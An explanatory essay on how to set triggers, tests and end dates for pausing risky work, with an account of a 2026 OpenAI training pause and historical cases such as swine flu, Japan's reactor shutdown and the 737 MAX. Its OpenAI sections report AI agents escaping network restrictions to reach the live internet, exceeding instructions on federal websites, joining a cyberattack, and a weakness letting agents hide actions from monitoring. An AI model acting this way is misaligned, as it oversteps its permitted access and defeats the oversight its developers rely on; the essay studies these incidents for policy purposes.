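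By the tests in this account, mirror life is not an emergency. Taking a year to study it would lose almost none of the available protection, and scientists have already held several meetings on the question. Early action still makes sense because it would disrupt so little. No company sells mirror cells, no patient depends on them, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without a living cell. If a restriction would sacrifice very little and prevent a very large harm, the action threshold is far below 1%. In ten years, some researchers may have built careers on the work and investors may have put money into it, which is Collingridge's reason for acting before a technology becomes established.

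At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary moratorium. Neither step is legally binding, and there is less agreement on which earlier work should be off limits. The hardest case is a mirror-image ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins. It could make long-lasting drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell much closer. A line drawn at the finished organism would be easy to recognize but would leave hardly any time to react. Drawing it at the ribosome would give more warning but rule out some useful chemistry.

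### OpenAI's pause of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the live internet. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to continue, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run, then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

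OpenAI had a clearer reason to stop than anyone in the other four cases. It had written down the conditions necessary for the work to be safe, and one of them had turned out to be false. Public pressure may also have played a part. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

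OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. Engineers can check whether a known gap is closed, but the second condition had no pass mark, so any amount of extra testing would satisfy it. OpenAI also told the public that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a standard that only the company could apply.

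OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed, and a serious one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. The pause led to repairs that protected others as well as OpenAI.

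Outsiders had much less evidence for judging whether the pause should have ended. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An outside team could have done the same kind of check before training resumed in October, which would have taken a few more days.

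An earlier pause gives a better idea of the disruption involved. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after one of its models took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter security that followed. Monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published the post on 18 August.

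A company that pauses alone bears such costs while its rivals keep working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its own guardrails prevent the behavior that might require such a pause. In the July statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. They pointed out that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself. In September, however, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Unless that changes, pauses will probably stay short and follow incidents at individual companies. An exception came in December, when the government reportedly asked two companies to pause their cryptography research.

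### How much testing is enough to resume

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, she argued that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. That is sensible, because a delay does not by itself make a model safer, but a lab also needs a reliable test of whether it has met the standard.

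Suppose a pause costs $100 million a month and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of $2 billion a month. Another month is worthwhile as long as the probability of danger is above 0.1/2, or 5%. At the start of the pause, the probability is 20%. The developer makes repairs and runs a test like the one in the earlier example, which raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. A clean result lowers the probability to 4%, so the developer can resume.

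Suppose that the test catches only half of dangerous models and gives as many false alarms as before. A clean result lowers the probability only to about 17%. Bringing it below 5% would take clean results from nine independent tests in a row. A condition such as "after further testing" could mean either test, and a company in a hurry has a reason to choose the easier one. Whoever orders a pause should therefore say how good the test must be. One way to measure this is to plant known weaknesses in a system and count how many the testers find.

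### If-then commitments

In August OpenAI had also set a rule for pausing work in future. If its monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the rule specifies in advance what happens if staff are still unsure, nobody has to argue for stopping during those 30 minutes.

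An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular event occurs. A developer that makes one doesn't have to predict when the event will happen, and it can agree to a costly measure more easily while the event is still hypothetical, before customers are waiting for a product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers have built policies out of such promises. In a frontier safety policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability would trigger a response, and which safeguards it would then apply. Anthropic was following such a policy when it activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025.

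OpenAI's policy took effect in stages for a model called Astra. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. This means that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was right to add safeguards while it was still uncertain, because waiting for the final assessment would have left Astra under weaker monitoring for more than three weeks.

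Governments have begun to make such policies compulsory. Zhang and colleagues compare several sets of rules:

- California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's law has similar requirements, with 72 hours to report a safety incident.
- The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass it. They should report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.
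- In China, a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release.

Zhang and colleagues want China to make frontier safety policies mandatory. They argue that the policies fit the first two phases of China's emergency law, prevention and monitoring. The later phases, response and recovery, would need other plans. A safety policy can require a company to stop training a model but is much less useful once a thief has copied the model.

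### Watching for signs and adapting

If-then commitments are part of a wider method for planning when nobody can agree on a forecast. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) contrast "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials prepare for whatever looks most likely and most harmful, with "monitor-and-adapt" planning. In the second, officials start with steps that would be useful in many possible futures, decide which signs to watch, and agree on what to do if those signs appear.

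Under the British plan for flood defences along the Thames, officials track the sea level and other indicators, and bring work forward or delay it as the measurements change. In 2023 they decided to raise defences in parts of London by 2050 instead of 2065, mainly because the sea was rising faster than planners had assumed.

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it succeeds in half its attempts at some kind of attack. The success rate is rising by 5 percentage points a month, and new safeguards take four months to build. The rate will rise by 20 points in that time, so work on the safeguards must start at 30%. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, work must start at 10%. A company that kept the 30% trigger in its policy would then finish its safeguards two months late.

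Mengesha and colleagues think prediction has served governments badly. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the United Kingdom's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but officials hadn't planned for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. The UK's security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit would exclude mirror life, whatever its probability.

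### Preparing for an AI emergency

A trigger is of little use if nobody knows who should respond to it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company whose model is learning to escape human control. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to tell. The paper's ten recommendations include regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline staffed by experts, and government auditors who work inside the companies. It also calls for an emergency unit, written plans with triggers, a clear division of duties between agencies, and regular drills.

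Most of these ideas would cost little, and some would help with any kind of AI incident. Placing inspectors inside companies is the most intrusive, since they would see trade secrets, but it would make a government less dependent on what a company chooses to disclose. Drills are probably the best value because they show how long a response takes, which officials need to know to set a trigger.

Mengesha and colleagues try to work out which powers a government should prepare first. Across a wide range of imagined crises, they rate each power on whether officials could use it in time, how well it would work, what harm it might do and whether anything could replace it. They have rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, so they treat their results as illustrations. The ability to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the methods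 they tried for setting priorities. In some scenarios where humans lost control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 powers were indispensable, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail.

### Disputes about the trigger

A serious objection to all of these plans is that people will disagree about where to set a trigger or whether it has been met. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with a game in which groups had to contribute enough money to prevent a shared disaster. Most groups succeeded when players knew exactly how much was needed, but every group failed when players knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. Each player could then hope that the amount was low, and gave less.

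AI companies' thresholds have the same weakness. They differ substantially between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a model has crossed one. Even a threshold everyone accepts can lead to a dispute over what the company must do next. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model in the high-risk category for cybersecurity without the safeguards its own framework required. Fortune (2026) noted that California law now obliges companies to keep such commitments, so vague wording in a safety framework can raise a legal question.

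A company can also change its policy. By August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Some revision is necessary, as the flood planners' experience shows. But a company that revises a threshold just as its new model reaches it will look self-serving, even if it has a good reason. It should publish the old and new versions with an explanation, and apply the stricter one to any model already in testing.

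Disputes are easier to avoid if the trigger is an event that anyone with access to the records can check, such as the model reaching the internet. Whether the model could cause severe harm is a matter of judgment. Where a judgment is unavoidable, the plan should name someone independent to make it, set a deadline, and state what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline and states what happens in the meantime, but leaves the judgment to the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of the kind the company had halted continues. Such documentation gives a reviewer a list of assumptions to check, and the failure of any one can serve as a trigger.

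### End dates and Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the classic argument for limiting emergency measures in advance. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the US government expanded in each great crisis of the twentieth century and then shrank again, but never quite to its earlier size. He compared the process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. Officials try to preserve new agencies, beneficiaries defend their programs, and the public gets used to powers it would once have resisted. For example, employers still deduct federal income tax from most workers' wages, a practice that began in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

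Higgs's argument does not cover every case. The government dropped most wartime price controls soon after the war, and NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years. Governments have also grown in decades without a crisis, so crises can't be the only cause. But he was right that somebody usually has a reason to keep an emergency power, while the people who would gain from its removal are often too scattered to organize.

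The two common remedies are review clauses and end dates. A review clause obliges someone to reconsider a measure at a set time, but the measure stays if they do nothing. With an end date, the measure lapses unless someone renews it. End dates are therefore the stronger protection, though measures often outlast them. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

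An end date is useful only if renewal takes some effort. A president who can renew an emergency with a signature will usually do so, since the political risk of ending it too early is greater than the trouble of signing. The pesticide rules are better designed, because the EPA can prolong an emergency suspension only by starting full cancellation proceedings, in which it must defend its evidence. It also helps to limit the number of renewals and have someone other than the original decision-maker approve them.

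A pause can expire while the threat remains, and a company facing a 30-day pause might wait it out. So a pause needs an end date and a test that allows work to resume sooner, and officials need the power to renew the pause if the company has failed the test. The official who orders the pause should write down these terms before anyone knows the test result.

The sample order below is for an incident like OpenAI's. The periods and numbers are only examples, and a government would need a law allowing its regulator to issue such an order.

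- Trigger: A model in training or testing reaches a network that its developer had told the regulator it could not reach. If the developer disputes this, it has 48 hours to show from its records that it did not happen.
- Scope: The developer stops training and testing that model, and any more capable one, with tools or network access. It may continue safety research on isolated machines. Other developers are not affected unless the regulator finds the same weakness in their systems.
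- Who decides: The head of the regulator issues the order. A panel of three experts, with no financial ties to the developer or its rivals, rules on any dispute within five days. The pause stays in force until it does.
- Evidence needed to lift it: The developer shows how the model got out and closes that route. An outside team then spends ten working days trying to break out with the strongest model available, and fails. Before starting, the team must have found at least nine of ten weaknesses planted in a copy of the system. The regulator publishes the decision to lift the pause within two days.
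- Expiry: The order lapses after 30 days. The panel may renew it once, for another 30 days, if the developer has failed the test or the regulator publishes new evidence of danger. Any longer pause requires a vote of the legislature.

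## What over-reaction and under-reaction have cost

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that other writers had described as government restrictions on things that turned out to be harmless. They accepted only four, although people who distrust precaution say that cautious governments keep making this mistake.

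Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from four publications. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, then at journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the feared danger did not exist.

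| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

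The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, extra corn planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did little damage that year, and the long American reluctance to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

An earlier version of the count appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the count labelled many highly uncertain risks "real", sometimes by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measured value. The share of false alarms also depends on the 32 unsettled cases, and would rise from 5% to 41% if all of them turned out to be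 harmless.

The definition is also narrow. It excludes expensive measures against real but tiny dangers, which many people would call over-reaction. It excludes the MMR scare because no government restricted the vaccine, although many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. The 88 cases are critics' favourite examples, so the count is good evidence that critics' lists are unreliable, but it can't show how often regulators in general go too far.

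The cases on the other side have a similar bias. Hansen and Tickner's review is part of *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes mostly about hazards that governments ignored for too long. By the European Environment Agency's own count, only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary actions. Individual cases are therefore more useful than totals, because they show what caused the losses.

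### Vaccinating a country against swine flu

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40–50 million people. In the past, new strains had appeared near the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. In March, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would pay for enough vaccine for every American.

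The swine flu pandemic that officials feared in 1976 never came. Sencer and Millar (2006), who helped lead the vaccination campaign, report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* estimates about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would mean about 450 extra cases. It also reports that 3–10% of patients with the syndrome die, so the campaign may have caused about 14 to 45 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the same rate of extra cases for 1976 but notes that later research on the link has been inconsistent, with some studies finding none.

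More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner report that the government paid $83 million in compensation, and that with legal and administrative costs the total probably matched the $100 million the health department had spent on the campaign.

The decision whether to make the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew it in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Normally they would then have slaughtered the roosters, and they could not have resumed production for several months. But nobody had to decide in March whether to inject the vaccine. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had put both decisions into one memorandum with a two-week deadline. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their 1978 report to the next health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg argue that officials should have separated the two.

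Neustadt and Fineberg would have accepted Sencer's plan if he had tied the start of injections to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and his colleagues had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea because flu might spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. They had a precedent in the 1957 pandemic, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available vaccine before massive outbreaks began. Some state officials who doubted the campaign later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, but nobody had tested that.

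Making the vaccine was a sound decision. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Even ignoring the deaths, a $137 million program that prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic would be worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above 7%. Most experts thought the chance was below 50%, but it could still be well above 7%.

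The case for vaccinating 45 million people was much weaker by October, when the campaign began. About eight months had passed without a second outbreak. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. But Ford had no basis for changing course, because his health officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and refused to estimate how likely it was. Waiting for a trigger, such as a second outbreak, would have risked a late start, but the government would already have had the vaccine, and the 450 or so people who became ill after vaccination would probably have stayed well.

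### Closing Japan's reactors

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, and within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors. Much of the harm after the accident came from how people coped without the electricity those reactors had supplied. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

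Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used regional differences to estimate how many people died because Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Before the accident, some regions got 44% of their electricity from nuclear power and others almost none, so the shutdown raised prices much more in some regions than in others. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 largest cities. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. A separate projection put eventual deaths from the accident's radiation at 130.

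He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate a much larger number, nearly 7,710 deaths a year, and point to a different cause, the government's campaigns to save electricity. The campaigns set regional reduction targets of up to 15% and encouraged people to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C or to use fans. Deaths on very hot days rose most where the targets were highest. They estimate that higher prices explain only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use, which may be why Neidell and colleagues, who looked only at prices, found little effect in summer.

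The two annual estimates differ almost sevenfold, so the true number is very uncertain. If He and Tanaka are right about the cause, the government could have prevented many of the deaths without restarting any reactors, for instance by telling old people to keep their air conditioning on.

Neidell and colleagues went further in an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). They wrote that the shutdown seemed to have caused "more harm than good" because it killed more people than the accident did, even counting an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The introduction to the 2021 version leaves out both that conclusion and the evacuation deaths.

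Closing Japan's other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so it is a mistake to compare the shutdown with the accident that had already happened. If another accident killed as many people as the first, about 1,360 including deaths from the evacuation, the reactors would have had to cause more than three such accidents in four years to match the shutdown's 4,500 deaths. An accident near Tokyo might have been far worse, but even one that killed 45,000 people would have needed a 10% chance of happening in those four years for the expected deaths to match. On these figures, keeping every reactor closed for so long was an over-reaction, though a short shutdown for inspections could still have been worthwhile.

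Germany also sped up its plans to close reactors after Fukushima. The 2019 version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) put the deaths at 1,100 a year. The published version of the study (2022) lowered the estimated cost to €3–8 billion a year, but still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

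### Weak encryption that outlived its purpose

Some restrictions do harm long after officials have lifted them. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its export. American firms that sold browsers and server software abroad had to include a weak "export-grade" mode, which exchanged secrets using keys of at most 512 bits that intelligence agencies could break but ordinary criminals could not. The government dropped most of the limits by 2000, but programmers left the weak mode in their software because removing it might have cut off old customers.

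In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, could ask a website for its old 512-bit export-grade key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this weak key even though they had not requested it. By then anyone could break such a key in several hours by renting about $100 worth of computing. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's.

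Logjam followed in May. It used a flaw in the rules for agreeing on a key, so even a browser without the FREAK bug could end up with export-grade protection. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Many of them used the same few numbers in their calculations, and after about a week of preparation the researchers could break individual connections in around a minute.

There were no reports at the time of criminals using either attack, so the known cost was mostly the repairs. The controls may also have helped intelligence agencies in the 1990s, by an amount outsiders can't measure. But the government had deliberately built a weakness into products its own citizens would also use, and had no plan for removing it. An end date for the export rule would not have solved this, because companies would also have needed a date for deleting the weak mode.

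### Asbestos and the 737 MAX

Under-reaction can last much longer, because nobody has to renew a decision to do nothing. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, and the European Union did not agree on a full ban until 1999. By the mid-1960s, doctors had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that appears decades after exposure. The asbestos chapter of the first *Late lessons* volume cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion). Asbestos also prevented fires, so a ban in 1898 would have had real drawbacks, but that argument was much weaker by 1965.

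US aviation officials had just over four months between the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX and the second. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

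The analysts' estimate of 15 accidents covered 30 to 45 years and assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft. Only about 350 were in service by March 2019. If the accidents were spread evenly, the chance that one of those 350 would crash in any five months would be only 1–2%. Someone who trusted that figure could have thought it safe enough to wait for the new software instead of grounding the aircraft at once.

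The number was unreliable because the analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would recognize the problem and react correctly within about ten seconds, while several alarms were going off. The evidence from Indonesia was much less encouraging. The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned on two consecutive flights. The first crew coped with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, but the second crew was unable to cope.

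Those pilots had not received the FAA's instructions, so the record was not a fair test of the instructions. Still, if half of all crews failed instead of one in a hundred, the estimated risk would be 50 times as high, and another crash within months would be quite likely. The FAA could have tested the new instructions on ordinary crews in a simulator that reproduced the fault before relying on them. The test would have taken days, and grounding the planes until it was finished would have been justified.

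### Tornado warnings that people ignore

Over-reaction can also cause under-reaction later, because people stop listening. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, such as the strength of the tornado, they found that a false alarm rate one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

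Simmons and Sutter also found that earlier warnings reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them. If forecasters waited for more certainty, they would issue fewer false alarms but warn people later, and the effects on casualties would roughly cancel out. Better radar can both reduce false alarms and allow earlier warnings.

Surveys leave some doubt about how the effect works. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports answers from more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Survey answers are weaker evidence than data on deaths, but residents who don't know the local rate can hardly be reacting to it precisely. An official should count lost trust as a harm of a false alarm without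 assuming that a single one will make people ignore the next.

### Why officials keep making both mistakes

The political scientist Moshe Maor first explained over-reaction as a mistake. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) starts from the psychological finding that many people are overconfident and put too much faith in their intuitions. Maor describes four kinds of over-reaction, depending on whether the event is good or bad news and whether officials overestimate their information or judge it accurately. Officials can therefore understand a danger correctly and still do too much about it.

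In his later *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2021), Maor argues that leaders often over-react or under-react on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. They may do too much in order to match or exceed the public's mood and take credit for it, or too little in order to avoid blame, and then deliberately over-react later. In *The implications of the emerging disproportionate policy perspective*, Maor adds that leaders sometimes design an extreme option as a signal, without planning to carry it out.

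Better information will correct an honest mistake but not a deliberate one. A leader who gains from looking tough has no reason to heed a study showing that the danger is small. In such cases, rules written in advance are more useful than advice because voters and courts can see when a leader breaks them.

Agencies also have their own reasons to avoid recognizing a harm, even when the evidence is strong. Hansen and Tickner describe three that the public health researchers David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden gave in 1987. Once an agency admits that a harm exists, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner. The remedy often conflicts with other goals, such as economic growth. And the industry concerned may accuse the agency of spreading hysteria.

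News coverage draws attention towards dramatic events. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters. They estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on US television news. Coverage also affected government decisions, as the US was less likely to send relief for disasters during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for them.

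People also make this mistake without prompting from officials. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra traffic caused about 1,500 road deaths in the following year. Each crash was a local story, so hardly anyone noticed the total. Fear of one spectacular attack using a new technology may similarly draw staff and money away from routine work that would prevent more harm, such as updating hospital computers.

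### Why the result is a poor guide to the decision

In the late 1990s programmers around the world checked old software that stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost started at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax, although successful repairs would also have led to a quiet New Year.

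People can tell them apart by looking at places where the repairs were missing or incomplete. Italy and South Korea had done much less than the United States and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison is not quite fair, because those countries benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the mistake until May. The danger was real, but companies could probably have left many minor systems alone until they failed.

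A good decision can look foolish even when the record of what happened is perfect. Suppose an official acts only when the chance of danger is at least 10%, because the measure imposes little burden and the possible harm is large. If the chance is exactly 10% each time, about nine in ten measures will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though every decision to act was right. By the same reasoning, if only 4 of the 88 regulatory measures in Hansen and Tickner's count really were false alarms, regulators were probably waiting until they were almost certain, and so acting too late.

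A poor decision can also turn out well. In 1976 the World Health Organization recommended a policy of "wait and see" on swine flu, which later seemed right. But according to *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010), it chose that policy largely because its member states could not make enough vaccine. It also relied on an uneven system for detecting outbreaks. If the virus had returned, many countries would have learned of it late and had no vaccine to give people.

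Sencer and Millar still defend the American campaign by arguing that when lives are at stake, it is better to over-react than to under-react. That is a reasonable defence of buying the vaccine on the evidence available in March, but it does not work as a general rule, because over-reaction can also kill people, as it did in Japan and probably in their own campaign.

The fairest way to judge a decision is by what the people who made it knew and could have found out at the time, which requires a written record from the time. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to publish every important assumption before a decision, including seemingly minor ones such as how many doses each person would need. In 1976 children turned out not to respond to a single dose. A published list would have shown officials which parts of the plan were failing while they could still change it.

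### Signs of each mistake while it is happening

Over-reaction often begins when officials put several decisions under one deadline. The quickest check is to ask which actions will no longer be possible next week, and to postpone decisions on the rest. In the 1976 US swine flu response, the only decision that could not wait was whether to keep the roosters needed to produce fertilized eggs for the vaccine.

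Another sign is that nobody can say what evidence would change the plan. One adviser asked Sencer that question in 1976, but the advisory committee did not answer it.

A plan that covers the worst case but not the most likely one is also a bad sign. If no pandemic came, millions of people would be getting injections against a disease nobody had. Some would fall ill by chance soon afterwards, and newspapers would blame the vaccine. That happened within days, when three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the deaths, but the campaign's leaders had not prepared the public for such coincidences.

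Officials should be suspicious of unanimous advice if the advisers think the decision has already been made. Ford's scientists voted unanimously for the campaign, but many felt the meeting was a formality. Officials should also ask what people will use instead, or do without, once a measure starts. Japan's government asked the public to use less air conditioning and seems to have thought too little about how this would affect old people in a hot summer.

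Under-reaction is harder to notice because there is no announcement to argue about. The clearest sign is an agency that acts with much less urgency than its own estimate of the danger warrants. The FAA did this in December 2018, and a colleague from another department could have seen it by comparing two documents. The next check is whether the plan depends on someone performing well under pressure, and whether anyone has tested that.

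Officials who say there is "no evidence of harm" should be able to name the study that looked for it. The phrase means little when the harm takes thirty years to appear, as with asbestos, or when nobody has collected the data. In about a third of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, the evidence was unsettled and critics had treated the lack of proof of harm as proof of safety.

Missed deadlines are another warning, especially when missing them has no consequences, as with the overdue study of the weedkiller DCPA. How other competent authorities respond to the same facts can also be a warning. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, three days after the second crash, China, the European Union and most other countries had already done so.

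## The December 2026 warnings about encryption, taken step by step

Nobody yet knows how the newest case will turn out, so hindsight cannot distort our judgment. During 2026, AI companies privately told the US government that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In early December the government made part of this public. Organizations then had to decide how fast to replace their encryption without knowing which kinds were weak.

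### Private findings and published papers

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an exclusive report for Axios (VandeHei, 2026), describes private conversations that had been going on since the summer. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

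On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a different subject, a new way for a quantum computer to attack some hard puzzles about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal Claude model had found the attack. Governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and two of its main new standards depend on puzzles of this kind. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

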